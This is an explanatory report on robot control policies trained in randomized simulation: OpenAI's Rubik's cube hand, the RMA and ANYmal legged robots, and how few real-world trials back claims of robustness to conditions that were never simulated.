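# Robot policies trained in randomized simulation that withstand conditions never simulated: what the reports show

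## How robot policies are trained in simulation, and what "never simulated" can mean

A robot policy is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors, many times a second. Engineers long wrote these functions by hand from equations of motion, but many now have a computer learn them by trial and error. A real robot would break long before it completed enough trials, so the trials usually take place in a physics simulator. This program takes the motor commands and the positions and speeds of the robot and the objects around it, and computes where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later.

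Simulators get some of the physics wrong and leave much of it out. Even so, researchers have reported that policies trained only in simulation can cope with conditions that were never simulated. For example, a robot hand turned a Rubik's cube with some of its fingers tied together, and legged robots crossed snow. The strength of this evidence depends on exactly what the training lacked, which is hard to determine, and on how many attempts each result is based on.

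### Training on varied physics

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues taught a robot arm to push a puck across a table to a target. Their policy receives 52 numbers, including the joints' angles and speeds and the puck's position, and returns seven, one for the angle by which each joint should move next. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which the computer runs the policy, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy so that later runs score higher. The reward at each step was 0 if the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. Training used about 100 million simulated samples and took about eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

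A policy trained in a single simulated world tends to exploit that world's errors. For example, it may learn a push that works only because the simulated puck slides a little too easily. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the "reality gap" as the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the "performance gap" as the difference between a policy's scores in the two. A policy that tolerates the differences between the environments can close the performance gap even if the reality gap remains.

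Dynamics randomization aims at that tolerance. It means training in a simulator whose physical parameters, such as friction and mass, the program draws at random for each run. Take friction. Before each simulated run of about four seconds, the program drew the puck's friction coefficient from a range of 0.1 to 5 and held it fixed until the run ended. In one run the puck glides; in the next it sticks. A push tuned to one value fails at many of the others, so learning favours behaviour that works across the range. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters, among them the mass of each arm segment, the height of the table, the delay between commands and the noise in the sensors. In symbols, training maximizes

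J(π) = E[ R(π, μ) ], with μ drawn from ρ,

where R(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π collects on average when the simulator runs with parameters μ, ρ is the distribution that supplies the draws, and E is the average over them. Worlds outside ρ do not enter this average. Whatever a policy achieves there is a by-product of what it learned inside.

The term covers only physics. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) lists random changes to colours, textures and lighting separately, as visual randomization. The idea of varying the physics predates the puck experiment. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces one of the first such transfers to 2015, when a small humanoid carried out motions that a computer had planned across several different models of its physics.

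Zero-shot transfer means using a policy on a real robot with no further training after simulation. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe it as an adaptation budget of zero, though the simulated training still takes resources. On the real arm, the best policy of Peng and colleagues had a success rate (the share of trials that reach a goal defined beforehand) of 89% over 28 trials. A simpler network trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 trials (67%). The same network trained without randomization, their baseline, failed in all 10. Even with so few trials, the difference between these two results is unlikely to be due to chance.

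They also ran ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient to see what it contributed. Keeping the puck's friction constant during training lowered the best policy's success rate from 89% to 48% (27 trials). Fixing the delay between commands lowered it to 29% (17 trials), and training without sensor noise lowered it to 25% (12 trials). There were too few trials to rank these ingredients, but delay and noise clearly mattered, though most people don't think of either when they hear of varied physics.

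### How a policy adjusts during a run

A policy trained to do well on average across many simulated worlds may treat slippery and sticky tables alike, so it must use a push that is tolerable on both but not ideal for either. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, call the result over-conservative. A policy that could tell the two tables apart would do better, and it could infer the difference from the puck's recent motion. If a command that should slide the puck three centimetres slides it five, the table is slippery and the next push should be gentler.

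The best puck-pushing policy has a memory for this purpose. It is a recurrent network, whose internal state summarizes past positions and commands. It receives no friction reading and no instruction to estimate friction. Training reinforces any use of the summary that improves the score. The policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials (89%) and the one without in 8 of 12 (67%), which suggests that memory helps, though chance could explain the difference. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) later reported clear signs of the same kind of adjustment in a policy with memory.

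Kumar and colleagues used two networks to control Unitree's A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. Ten times a second, the first network condenses the last half second of states and commands into eight numbers that represent the current conditions. The second uses those numbers and the robot's present state to set targets for the twelve leg joints a hundred times a second. The first network learns in simulation, where the program can supply the correct output for every run. Its inputs come from proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints and body motion, without cameras or other outward sensors: joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, and which feet are touching the ground.

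Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers only need to lead to suitable leg movements and need not describe the conditions accurately. This may let the policy cope with conditions it never met in simulation. For example, ground that the simulator cannot represent may produce half a second of motion much like that of a heavy load, and the response learned for heavy loads may then work, though nothing in the method guarantees it.

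Beneath the learned part sits ordinary feedback control. On the A1 a fixed rule converts each joint target into a torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed,

with Kp = 55 and Kd = 0.8. A motionless joint that hangs 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target gets 5.5 newton-metres towards it, whether mud, a load or a worn gear holds it back. The rule contains no description of the cause and needs none. It does have limits, since motors can only push so hard and no torque rule will find a better foothold. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend faster low-level control for just this reason, as a way to absorb physics that the simulator omits.

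When a robot withstands a condition that was never simulated, the reason may therefore be memory, feedback or sturdy legs, and not necessarily randomization. He and Xu similarly note that methods for crossing the reality gap combine well, but that matched ablations are needed to tell their contributions apart.

### Three senses of "never simulated"

Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the real puck. No simulated run had contained a packet of anything. The policy still succeeded in 91% of trials, and the error they give for that rate, ±0.04, corresponds to roughly fifty attempts. But the packet's main effect was to lower the friction, and training had covered friction from 0.1 to 5. The object was absent from training while its mechanical effect was present. This is the weakest thing "never simulated" can mean. The policy has no input in which a packet could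 appear as a packet; it receives positions and speeds, and by that measure the packet was a slippery puck, of which training had supplied a great many. (The case is not quite pure, because the crisps also altered the contact in ways that a single friction coefficient may miss.)

A stronger claim is that a parameter took a value outside the training range. In training, the simulated A1 carried between 0 and 6 kilograms, but Kumar and colleagues loaded the real one with up to 12, its own weight. The simulator included payloads, but none that heavy, so the policy had to extrapolate. Success is more impressive the further the value is from the training range. Their simulated tests extended the payload only slightly, to 7 kilograms, and widened the friction range from 0.05–4.5 to 0.04–6.0. Such claims are the easiest to check if someone has measured the real value, which is much less work for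 a payload than for a muddy path.

The strongest claim is that the simulator did not model a physical effect at all. Aljalbout and colleagues list many effects that could qualify. Most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, but real ones bend and vibrate. Real batteries also lose voltage under load, parts wear, and motors heat up. The A1's policy was trained in a rigid-body simulator, yet the real robot walked over a memory-foam mattress. No setting of friction, payload or motor strength makes a rigid floor sink under a foot and slowly recover, as foam does. Training could not have rewarded the right response to foam itself, so success on it must come from something that also works outside the training conditions.

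It is also the hardest claim to establish. The simulator has no battery, but battery sag weakens the motors by lowering the voltage, and Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength between 90% and 110% in training. Training therefore covered the mechanical effect of a modest sag, though not its cause. Some of this doubt applies even to the mattress, since the simulated ground was uneven and a foot sinking into foam is somewhat like a foot stepping into a dip. For any natural surface, one has to ask what forces it exerted on the robot and whether some combination of simulated parameters had already produced similar ones, which a list of terrains does not show.

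### What a handful of trials can show

Suppose a robot crosses a patch of ground in every one of n independent trials. Its failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which that chance has dropped to 5%; any higher rate would make the clean record a rarer fluke still. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

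p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 45% for n = 5, 26% for n = 10 and 3% for n = 100. Five clean crossings are thus compatible with a robot that falls almost every other time. Medicine has used the same arithmetic for decades: *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the formula for small trials in which no patient comes to harm, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember its shortcut, 3/n for n above 30, whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

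When some trials succeed and some fail, the result is usually summarized with a two-sided interval. For two successes in ten trials, the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval is about 2.5% to 56%. If the true success rate were 2.5%, only one in forty ten-trial series would have two or more successes, and if it were 56%, two or fewer would be equally rare. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes this interval as the common choice for success rates. The Wilson method, an approximation that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates, gives 6% to 51% for the same result. With either method, ten trials can barely distinguish a policy that almost never works from one that works half the time.

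Ten trials per condition is nonetheless common. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 with real-robot experiments, 19 never state how many trials they ran, and ten is the most common count among those that report one for each condition. Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials, and *PhAIL* (2026) gives a figure of about 380 for five points. Abuelsamen adds that for claims about new objects, the sample size that matters is the number of objects. A hundred pushes of a puck with one packet of crisps attached provide good evidence about that packet but very little about other objects.

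All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of interest. Independence is easy to arrange in a simulator. *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, starts every run from a fresh random state before applying the exact interval. Outdoors, ten walks in one afternoon share a robot, an operator and a strip of ground, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that such trials may be correlated. Ten correlated trials can provide much less information than ten independent ones.

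The other assumption can fail more abruptly. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganized, it succeeded in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions. The exact confidence interval for 13 of 20 runs from 41% to 85%, and it accounts only for chance variation in the original laboratory setup. This policy learned from human demonstrations, but the same limit applies to policies trained in simulation.

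Showing that something can happen takes much less evidence than estimating how often it happens. One honest film of a robot walking through snow would disprove the claim that no policy trained in a simulator can do it. The same film is nearly useless for estimating the failure rate, because with n = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95%. Even that bound assumes that the team chose the trial before seeing its result. A clip picked from an unknown number of attempts supports no bound at all. Similarly, one recorded fall proves that a policy can fall but doesn't show whether it falls every few minutes or once a year.

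## OpenAI's robot hand with a rubber glove and tied fingers

In October 2019 OpenAI released a film of a robot hand that keeps turning a Rubik's cube even when it wears a rubber glove, has some of its fingers strapped together, is under a blanket, or is poked with a pen or a plush giraffe. Its policy was trained only in simulation. OpenAI published no trial counts for the glove or the giraffe, but it did count trials of the undisturbed hand, and those figures help to interpret the film.

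### The hand and its policy

The Shadow Dexterous Hand is a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. Motors in its base move the joints through tendons. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues had already taught one to turn a block to requested orientations. A Rubik's cube is harder to handle than a block because its faces jam when they are slightly out of line, and the hand must turn one face without disturbing the rest.

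An ordinary program, Kociemba's algorithm, computes the solution to the puzzle as a list of steps, and the policy only carries them out one at a time. Each step is either a rotation (a quarter turn of the top face) or a flip (rolling the whole cube so that another face comes to the top). Akkaya and colleagues count each completed step as one success.

About twelve times a second, the policy receives the positions of the five fingertips from a motion-capture system, the position and orientation of the cube, the angles of its six faces, and the current goal. It returns a small change in angle for each of 20 joints or joint pairs. A second network, also trained on simulated data, estimates the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. The face angles come either from this second network or from a cube with built-in sensors that sends them over Bluetooth.

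The policy is a recurrent network trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. To find out what its memory held, the researchers trained small separate networks to predict the cube's size and mass from it. After a few seconds of handling, these networks could identify whether a simulated cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. Their predictions about the cube's mass were right only 50–60% of the time, little better than guessing.

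### How automatic domain randomization works

For the block, Andrychowicz and colleagues had set the range of every parameter by hand. Friction, for example, varied between 0.7 and 1.3 times its default value. Ranges that are too narrow give a policy that fails on the real hand, and ranges that are too wide make the task too hard to learn. Automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya and colleagues introduced with the cube, adjusts the ranges during training:

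1. Each parameter starts at a single value, calibrated on the real hand, so its lower and upper bounds coincide.
2. In about half of the runs, the program picks one parameter at random and fixes it at its lower or upper bound, with equal chances. It draws all the other parameters from their current ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task in that simulated world, and the program stores the number of successes under the chosen bound.
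4. When a bound has 240 results, the program averages them. If the average is 20 successes or more, the bound moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or fewer, the bound moves inward by 0.02. The program then clears the results and starts again.
5. In the remaining runs, the program draws every parameter from its range. The policy learns from both kinds of run.

The steps of 0.02 are on an internal scale, λ, which a formula converts into physical units. For the cube's size the formula is

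size = default size × e^(0.15 λ).

By the end of training, the simulated cubes measured between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres, with an average of 5.7. That range corresponds to λ between about −1 and 1. Reaching it took about 50 outward moves on each side, and so at least 12,000 test runs for each of the two bounds. By then, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

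Akkaya and colleagues summarize the breadth of all the ranges in one number, the average logarithm of their widths:

H = (1/d) × Σ log(upper bound − lower bound),

summed over the d parameters. For the cube, hand-set ranges scored at most −0.569 and the widest automatic ones 0.479. The difference of 1.048 means that the automatic ranges were typically about 2.9 times as wide (e^1.048), or more.

The fourth step shows that the ranges can narrow, though Irpan (2019), a robotics researcher who wrote a critique that month, thought they never did. A more serious limit is that the method only widens ranges for things the simulator models, so it can't add a blanket to a simulation that doesn't include one.

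### What the team counted and what it only filmed

To measure the hand's performance without disturbances, Akkaya and colleagues drew one scramble at random and had the hand apply it to a solved cube ten times. This is as hard as solving a scrambled cube and leaves less room for human error in the set-up. The scramble takes 26 rotations and 17 flips, for a total of 43 steps. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one step without completing it, or reached 50 successes.

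With the sensor cube, the best policy's ten trials ended after 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 successes. Six trials covered at least half the scramble (22 steps) and two covered all of it, giving the published success rates of 60% and 20%. When cameras alone read the faces, the trials ended after 31, 25, 21, 18, 17, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 successes, giving rates of 20% and 0%. Each rate comes from only ten trials, so its confidence interval is wide. The rates also depend on the cut-offs, since one trial with the sensor cube stopped one step short of the full scramble and two only just reached the halfway mark.

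In the body of their paper, Akkaya and colleagues stated that they did not quantify the tests with the glove, the straps, the blanket and the pokes, and that the hand could still perform "multiple face rotations and cube flips" in all of them. In the photo caption, they called the policy "robust to all of them". In OpenAI's announcement, they wrote that the hand managed "most flips and face rotations", though not at peak performance. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* went further and reported that the hand had "successfully solved the cube" under conditions such as these.

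These claims differ a good deal in strength. "Multiple" rotations and flips means at least two of each. Verifying "most" requires a count of attempts, which the team did not publish. Solving the cube from a full scramble takes dozens of steps in a row. "Robust" normally means that performance falls only a little, and verifying that requires success rates with and without the glove.

The modest sentence in the paper could be true even if the glove raised the hand's failure rate sevenfold. In the ten undisturbed trials with the sensor cube, the hand had 268 successes and eight failures (the other two trials reached the cap of 50), so about 3% of attempted steps failed. Suppose the glove raised that to 20%. The hand would still complete four steps in a row in 41% of attempts, often enough to film several rotations and flips, but it would complete all 43 steps less than once in 10,000 attempts.

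The published trials include a policy of roughly this kind. It trained for only two weeks with automatic domain randomization, at a quarter of the usual computing scale, and reached four or more successes in five of ten trials. It never got halfway through the scramble, which is too weak a result to call robust.

The evidence supports the sentence about multiple rotations and flips, not the caption, which is best read as loose shorthand for that sentence. Ten trials with the glove would have provided better evidence. The undisturbed hand usually takes about 7 seconds for a flip and 12 for a rotation, so the full scramble takes seven minutes. At that pace, ten trials would have needed little more than an hour of running time, though Akkaya and colleagues describe trials on the real hand as expensive.

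### How much of this was missing from training

Akkaya and colleagues add that the policy "was clearly not trained on" these conditions. Training included no gloves or giraffes, but the paper's appendix, which lists everything that varied in training, includes many of the mechanical effects of these conditions.

OpenAI put a rubber glove on the hand to change its friction and surface shape. Training varied the friction of the hand and cube, the size and position of the hand's surfaces, the stiffness of its joints and the softness of contacts, so the simulator had counterparts for a glove's main effects. Nobody reported the gloved hand's friction, so it is unknown whether it fell within the range used in training. The simulator had no direct counterpart for the wrinkling and stretching of rubber, because the simulated hand was made of rigid parts.

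A poke from a pen or a giraffe is a force on the cube or the fingers, and the simulator supplied forces in quantity. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already pushed the simulated block at random moments to represent physics that their simulator lacked. For the cube, Akkaya and colleagues replaced these pushes with something more elaborate, the random network adversary. It is a small neural network that disturbs the policy during training. At the start of each simulated run, the program gives the network new random weights, which then stay fixed until the run ends. The network takes in the fingertip positions and the state of the cube, and it interferes in two ways. It applies forces and torques to each of the cube's 26 pieces, and it changes the commands to the joints according to

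executed command = (1 − α) × policy's command + α × network's command.

The policy has full control when α is 0 and none when α is 1. Automatic domain randomization sets the range of α and the strength of the forces, and some joints can receive more interference than others in the same run. Because the network's inputs include fingertip positions, its interference can vary with the hand's posture, as the pull of a strap or a tight glove does.

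The researchers said the adversary was meant to capture physical effects that the simulator still lacked. They also tried adversaries that learned to make the policy fail, but random ones gave better results when they moved policies from one simulated setting to another. They suggest that variety helps more than a strong opponent. Irpan found this odd and suspected that the learned adversary may have needed better tuning. Either way, the policy had trained with unexplained pushes and joints that did not follow commands. Many of these disturbances resembled the effects of the giraffe, although the simulation never included one.

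The straps are a less clear case. Training varied how far joints could bend and how hard the motors could pull, and the adversary could move a finger away from where the policy sent it. But nothing on the list ties two fingers together so that neither can move without the other.

Only the blanket, which was used to hide the hand and cube, seems to have had no close counterpart in the simulation. The training images for the camera network varied the cameras, the lighting, the colours and materials of objects, and the picture noise, but the listed variations include no cloth or other covering object. The closest match is from the block project, where the simulator froze or hid a fingertip marker's reading for short periods, for example with a probability of 0.2 per second for one second at a time. This imitates losing track of a fingertip rather than the cube. The simulated fingers must also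 have hidden parts of the cube from the cameras, so the network was trained on some partial views.

The blanket test is the most interesting one and the hardest to interpret. Akkaya and colleagues do not state how much of the cube the blanket covered, for how long, or how many of the three cameras it blocked. Their announcement mentions cameras only for the cube's position and orientation in these tests, which suggests that sensors in the cube supplied the face angles. If so, the blanket would not have interrupted those readings, which were sent by radio.

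Effects missing from the simulation did stop the hand in two cases in the block project. The edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole, which the simulated hand did not have, and the policy got stuck. With a sphere, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. The researchers suspected that they should have randomized the rolling parameters, or that rolling objects are especially sensitive to flaws such as screw holes. The glove's effects resembled things in training and the screw hole's did not, even though the glove looks like a much bigger change.

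### A joint that stops working, in 10,000 simulated trials

Akkaya and colleagues ran one large test, in simulation, of a condition related to the tied fingers. The policy flipped a cube until it had completed 50 flips. After the tenth flip, they disabled a randomly chosen joint by preventing it from moving, and they made another such change after the thirtieth. For comparison, they ran trials with no disabled joints and trials with a joint disabled from the start. Across 10,000 trials, they recorded the time each flip took and the chance of failing at it.

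With the hand intact, the first flip was the slowest. Later flips settled at about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster, as the policy adjusted to the particular simulated world. When a joint stopped working midway through a trial, the failure rate jumped and then gradually declined, but it stayed higher than in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Those trials, in turn, always had a higher failure rate than trials with an intact hand. To explain why a midway break was worse than one from the start, the researchers suggest that the policy's memory may have settled on the old conditions, or that the policy may have had less time to learn about the broken joint. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the time per flip returns to the previous baseline after a disturbance, which is more optimistic than the paper's result for the broken joint.

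The training conditions did not include a frozen joint, so this is evidence that the policy can partly adapt to a fault it never practised. With 10,000 trials, chance has little effect on the results. The average times come only from trials that reached all 50 flips, which keeps the comparison fair from flip to flip but leaves out the trials that went worst (the failure rates include them). Everything except the broken joint also came from the simulator used in training, so the test measures adaptation to that one change, while a real hand with strapped fingers also differs from the simulation in other ways.

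The researchers repeated the test with two other changes. Wiping the policy's memory slowed the next flips but caused almost no failures, because the cube was already well positioned in the hand. Resampling all the physical parameters in the middle of a run caused more failures. The researchers suggest that the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the previous parameters.

### The 2018 policy on the revised hand

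The block-turning policy did much worse after hardware improvements that were not intended as a test. In 2018, it achieved a mean of 18.8 successes in a row over ten trials on the real hand. Before the cube experiments, the team extended the rubber on the fingertips to improve grip, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, reset the motors' torque limits and built a new cage for the cameras. When they ran the old policy again without changing it, the mean fell to 4.0.

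The ten original trials gave 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 successes, and the ten new ones gave 17, 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. By a rank test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in their set-up but don't identify which one. More rubber on the fingertips changes friction and surface shape, as the glove was meant to do. But the glove was used with a later policy trained on a much wider range of conditions, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do show that a good score on one version of a robot guarantees little about the score on the next.

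The team also trained new policies for the block and ran ten trials with each on the revised hand:

| Policy | Breadth of ranges (H) | Mean successes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original hand | not given | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, revised hand | not given | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-set ranges, 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, 0.6 days | −0.881 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
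| Automatic ranges, 4.4 days | −0.135 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, 13.8 days | 0.126 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 0.393 | 32.0 | 42 |

Akkaya and colleagues conclude that wider ranges improve transfer to the real hand. The results for policies with automatic ranges fit that conclusion, but those policies also differ in training time, so the effect of wider ranges can't be separated from that of longer training. The fair comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days with the same network and settings, where the one with automatic ranges achieved 13.3 successes and the one with hand-set ranges 2.7. Even there, the hand-set ranges were at a disadvantage because the team had tuned them for the old hardware and did not retune them. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that automatic ranges remove the need for retuning than that wider ranges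 improve transfer.

Good evidence does show, though, that randomization matters for ordinary transfer on this hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained block policies with some or all of the randomization removed and alternated their trials on the real hand so that wear would affect them equally. The mean was 18.8 with full randomization, 3.5 without varied physics, 3.5 without added effects such as delays, slack in the tendons and random pushes, and 1.1 with no randomization.

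The team's test of memory is weaker because they collected the trials of the policy without memory at a different time. That policy scored 4.7, which looks just as decisive, but the re-run of the 2018 policy shows that a hardware change alone can cause a drop that large.

None of these comparisons involved a glove, a strap or a blanket. Testing whether randomization made the difference in those conditions would have required putting the glove on a hand running a policy trained with narrower randomization. This test would have been awkward with the cube, because the matched policy with hand-set ranges averaged only 1.8 successes with bare fingers, but it would have worked with the block.

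### The dispute in 2019

The announcement drew quick criticism, most of it about the word "solve". Wiltz (2019) recounts the exchange in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, called OpenAI's presentation misleading, mainly because a conventional algorithm had worked out the solution. He also objected to the 20% success rate on the hardest scrambles, the lack of results with other objects and the sensors in the cube. He called the work itself impressive and suggested a title about "manipulating" a cube.

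Both the paper and the announcement name the algorithm that solves the cube, though Irpan points out that the narration of OpenAI's film never mentions it. This hardly matters for judging the robot, since the hand does the same physical work whatever plans the moves. The Next Web took a similar view in its report on the dispute, saying that a hand that doesn't drop things is harder to build than a program that solves the cube.

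The objection about the sensors is stronger. Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics work, replied that the team had results without them, but weaker ones, because of the limits of its camera system. Marcus then wrote that the success rate without sensors was zero, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published table gives zero in ten trials for the full scramble and 20% for half the scramble. Marcus was therefore right about the full scramble in the counted trials, but zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, so Zaremba could have been right about what the hand could do. Irpan made the more useful point that he could not find any statement in the announcement that the 60% depended on the sensor cube. Until he read the paper, he had assumed that the system relied on cameras alone.

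Irpan also questioned how much credit randomization deserved. He gave the example of a simulator without magnetism, which will never predict how two magnets move, however widely friction and mass are varied. In his experience, missing physics is often enough to make a policy fail, whatever the randomization. He pointed to the amount of careful modelling behind the cube result. Akkaya and colleagues had added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and recalibrated their movement. On a simplified cube with only two turning faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 rotations on the real hand, compared with 14.3 for one trained in the improved simulator, with ten trials each. This is hard to reconcile with the team's claim, in its announcement, that automatic domain randomization freed it from needing an accurate model of the world.

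The glove and giraffe tests received little of this scrutiny. Irpan, who had noticed the sensors by reading the paper closely, wrote that the result was "pretty robust", judging by the demonstrations.

### Robot hands in 2025 and 2026

Later projects often build disturbances into training. In *RFS* (2026), the simulator disturbs each joint at random every two to five steps so that the policy learns to recover. *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025), which deals with hinged tools, describes training in which the forces and torques on the hand and tool vary as a random walk. A push can therefore build up in one direction over time, as it does when something leans on the hand. Policies trained this way held the tool more firmly under external disturbances. If someone poked such a hand with a toy, the poke would be close to a training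 condition, so success would be evidence that the training worked but little evidence of how the policy handles conditions never simulated.

Automatic domain randomization also remains in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies it to a task in which a simulated Allegro hand, a widely used research model, keeps turning a large cube to new orientations. It fixes the breadth of randomization at −0.5 on the scale described above for every method, which avoids a confound in the OpenAI series, where breadth and training time rose together. It repeats each training run with five random seeds, and the best method averaged 12.3 successes in a row.

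*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports zero-shot transfer to real hands for grasping with controlled force and for turning objects in the hand, including irregular objects absent from training. Unfamiliar objects are "never simulated" only in the weakest sense. The method relies on simulated touch sensing and careful models of the motors as well, so randomization is only one possible explanation for the transfer.

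*ReDex* (2026) uses real-world data to handle the differences that remain between simulation and the real robot, where OpenAI simulated a still wider range of conditions. Its policies train with randomized object physics, controller settings and noise, and are then frozen. Physical corrections to individual fingers on the real robot provide data for a further policy that accounts for force. *ReDex* justifies this extra stage by citing variations in friction and mass, and hardware wear over time. Similar changes may have caused OpenAI's block-turning policy to stop working well between 2018 and 2019.

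These hands are hard to compare with OpenAI's, partly because trial counts are missing. Abuelsamen also found that 98 of the 113 surveyed papers define success, and no two of them define it the same way. Many successors adopted OpenAI's tolerance for turning a block, 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), or a stricter one, but they differ on when a trial ends. The field is also moving away from simulation as the main source of training. Of the 34 papers from 2025, 22 describe policies that learn from human demonstrations, as do 8 of the 13 from the part of 2026 that the survey covers.

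## The ANYmal robot in snow, mud and vegetation

OpenAI tested its robot hand in a laboratory, where the team chose every disturbance. The best-known similar claim about a walking robot comes from outdoor tests. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) reported that the four-legged ANYmal robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water using a policy trained only on rigid simulated ground. They called the policy "radically robust" and concluded that simulating the variety of the physical world may not be necessary.

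ANYmal is made by the company ANYbotics. Lee and colleagues used two generations of the robot, ANYmal-B and ANYmal-C, which differ in proportions, mass and motors. The policy is blind and works from proprioception alone. Commands from a person or a navigation program specify only which way to walk and which way to turn. The team did not retune the policy between terrains.

### A teacher that knows the ground and a student that infers it

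The simulated ground was rigid and had no vegetation. It came in three kinds: rough hills, fields of square blocks with random heights of up to 30 centimetres, and staircases with rises of 2 to 20 centimetres. The program randomized the friction under the feet, pushed the robot's body and added noise to the sensor readings, a far shorter list of variations than the one for OpenAI's robot hand. Friction coefficients centred on 0.7, or on 0.3 for a set of slippery hills, and never fell below 0.1.

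Lee and colleagues found that a blind network could not learn to walk on such ground, or even to keep its balance, by reinforcement learning alone. They attributed this to too little useful feedback from the reward, so they split the training into two stages.

In the first stage, a teacher policy trains by reinforcement learning with information that no real robot has. The simulator gives it the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the slope under the foot, the friction, the contact forces and any push on the body. One part of the teacher's network condenses these values into a short list of numbers, called the summary. Another part combines the summary with the robot's own joint and body readings and chooses the movement.

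In the second stage, a student policy learns to imitate the teacher without that information. Its extra input is instead a record of the last two seconds of proprioception, in 100 snapshots taken 20 milliseconds apart. Training minimizes

loss = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's summary − student's summary)².

The second term makes the student reproduce the teacher's description of the ground as well as its movements, so the student has to infer the information the teacher was given from what it senses through its legs. When the researchers dropped this term, the student succeeded less often on steps but performed similarly on slopes and under sideways pushes. During this stage, the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher supplies the correct output for each situation the student gets into, so the student gets practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The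 teacher took about 12 hours to train on a single desktop computer, and the student took about four.

Neither policy has to invent walking. A fixed formula raises and lowers each foot 1.25 times a second, and the policy adjusts it with 16 numbers. Four of them speed up or slow down the individual legs, and the other twelve shift the targets for the feet:

foot target = built-in stepping motion + policy's correction.

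The learned part therefore starts from legs that already step high and regularly, which is useful on almost any rough ground.

The last ingredient is a terrain curriculum, which chooses how hard the simulated ground should be:

1. For each kind of terrain, the program keeps ten settings, such as a particular width and height of stair.
2. The policy walks on ground built from each setting. The program records how much of the time the robot moves in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second, and calls this share the traversability.
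3. Every ten rounds of learning, the program weights each setting by how often its traversability fell between 0.5 and 0.9.
4. It draws ten new settings according to these weights, moves most of them to a neighbouring value, and now and then brings back an old one.

The training curriculum drops terrain that the policy crosses easily and terrain on which it always falls. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization also made training harder as the policy improved, but it did so by widening its ranges, which kept the easy cases. In simulated tests, a teacher trained on terrain drawn uniformly from the whole range had significantly lower success rates than one trained with the curriculum.

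### Speed, energy and falls in the forest

Lee and colleagues compared the policy with a model-based baseline, a controller that plans the robot's motion from equations. They measured both in a forest and calculated energy use as the motors' mechanical power output divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, a ratio with no unit.

| | Moss | Mud | Vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, speed (m/s) | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
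| Baseline, speed (m/s) | 0.199 | 0.197 | none given |
| Policy, energy cost | 0.423 | 0.692 | 1.23 |
| Baseline, energy cost | 0.625 | 0.931 | none given |

On moss, the policy was more than twice as fast as the baseline and used about a third less energy over the same distance. In mud, it was 1.7 times as fast and used about a quarter less energy. The policy "never failed in these experiments", but the baseline sometimes fell, and a person then set the robot upright again. The baseline's figures cover only the stretches it managed to walk.

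The speed advantage may be smaller than it looks. The baseline receives a target speed, whereas the policy receives only a direction. The baseline's two average speeds are almost identical and within 2% of 0.2 metres per second, one of the speeds the team commanded in its indoor tests, so someone probably commanded that speed here too.

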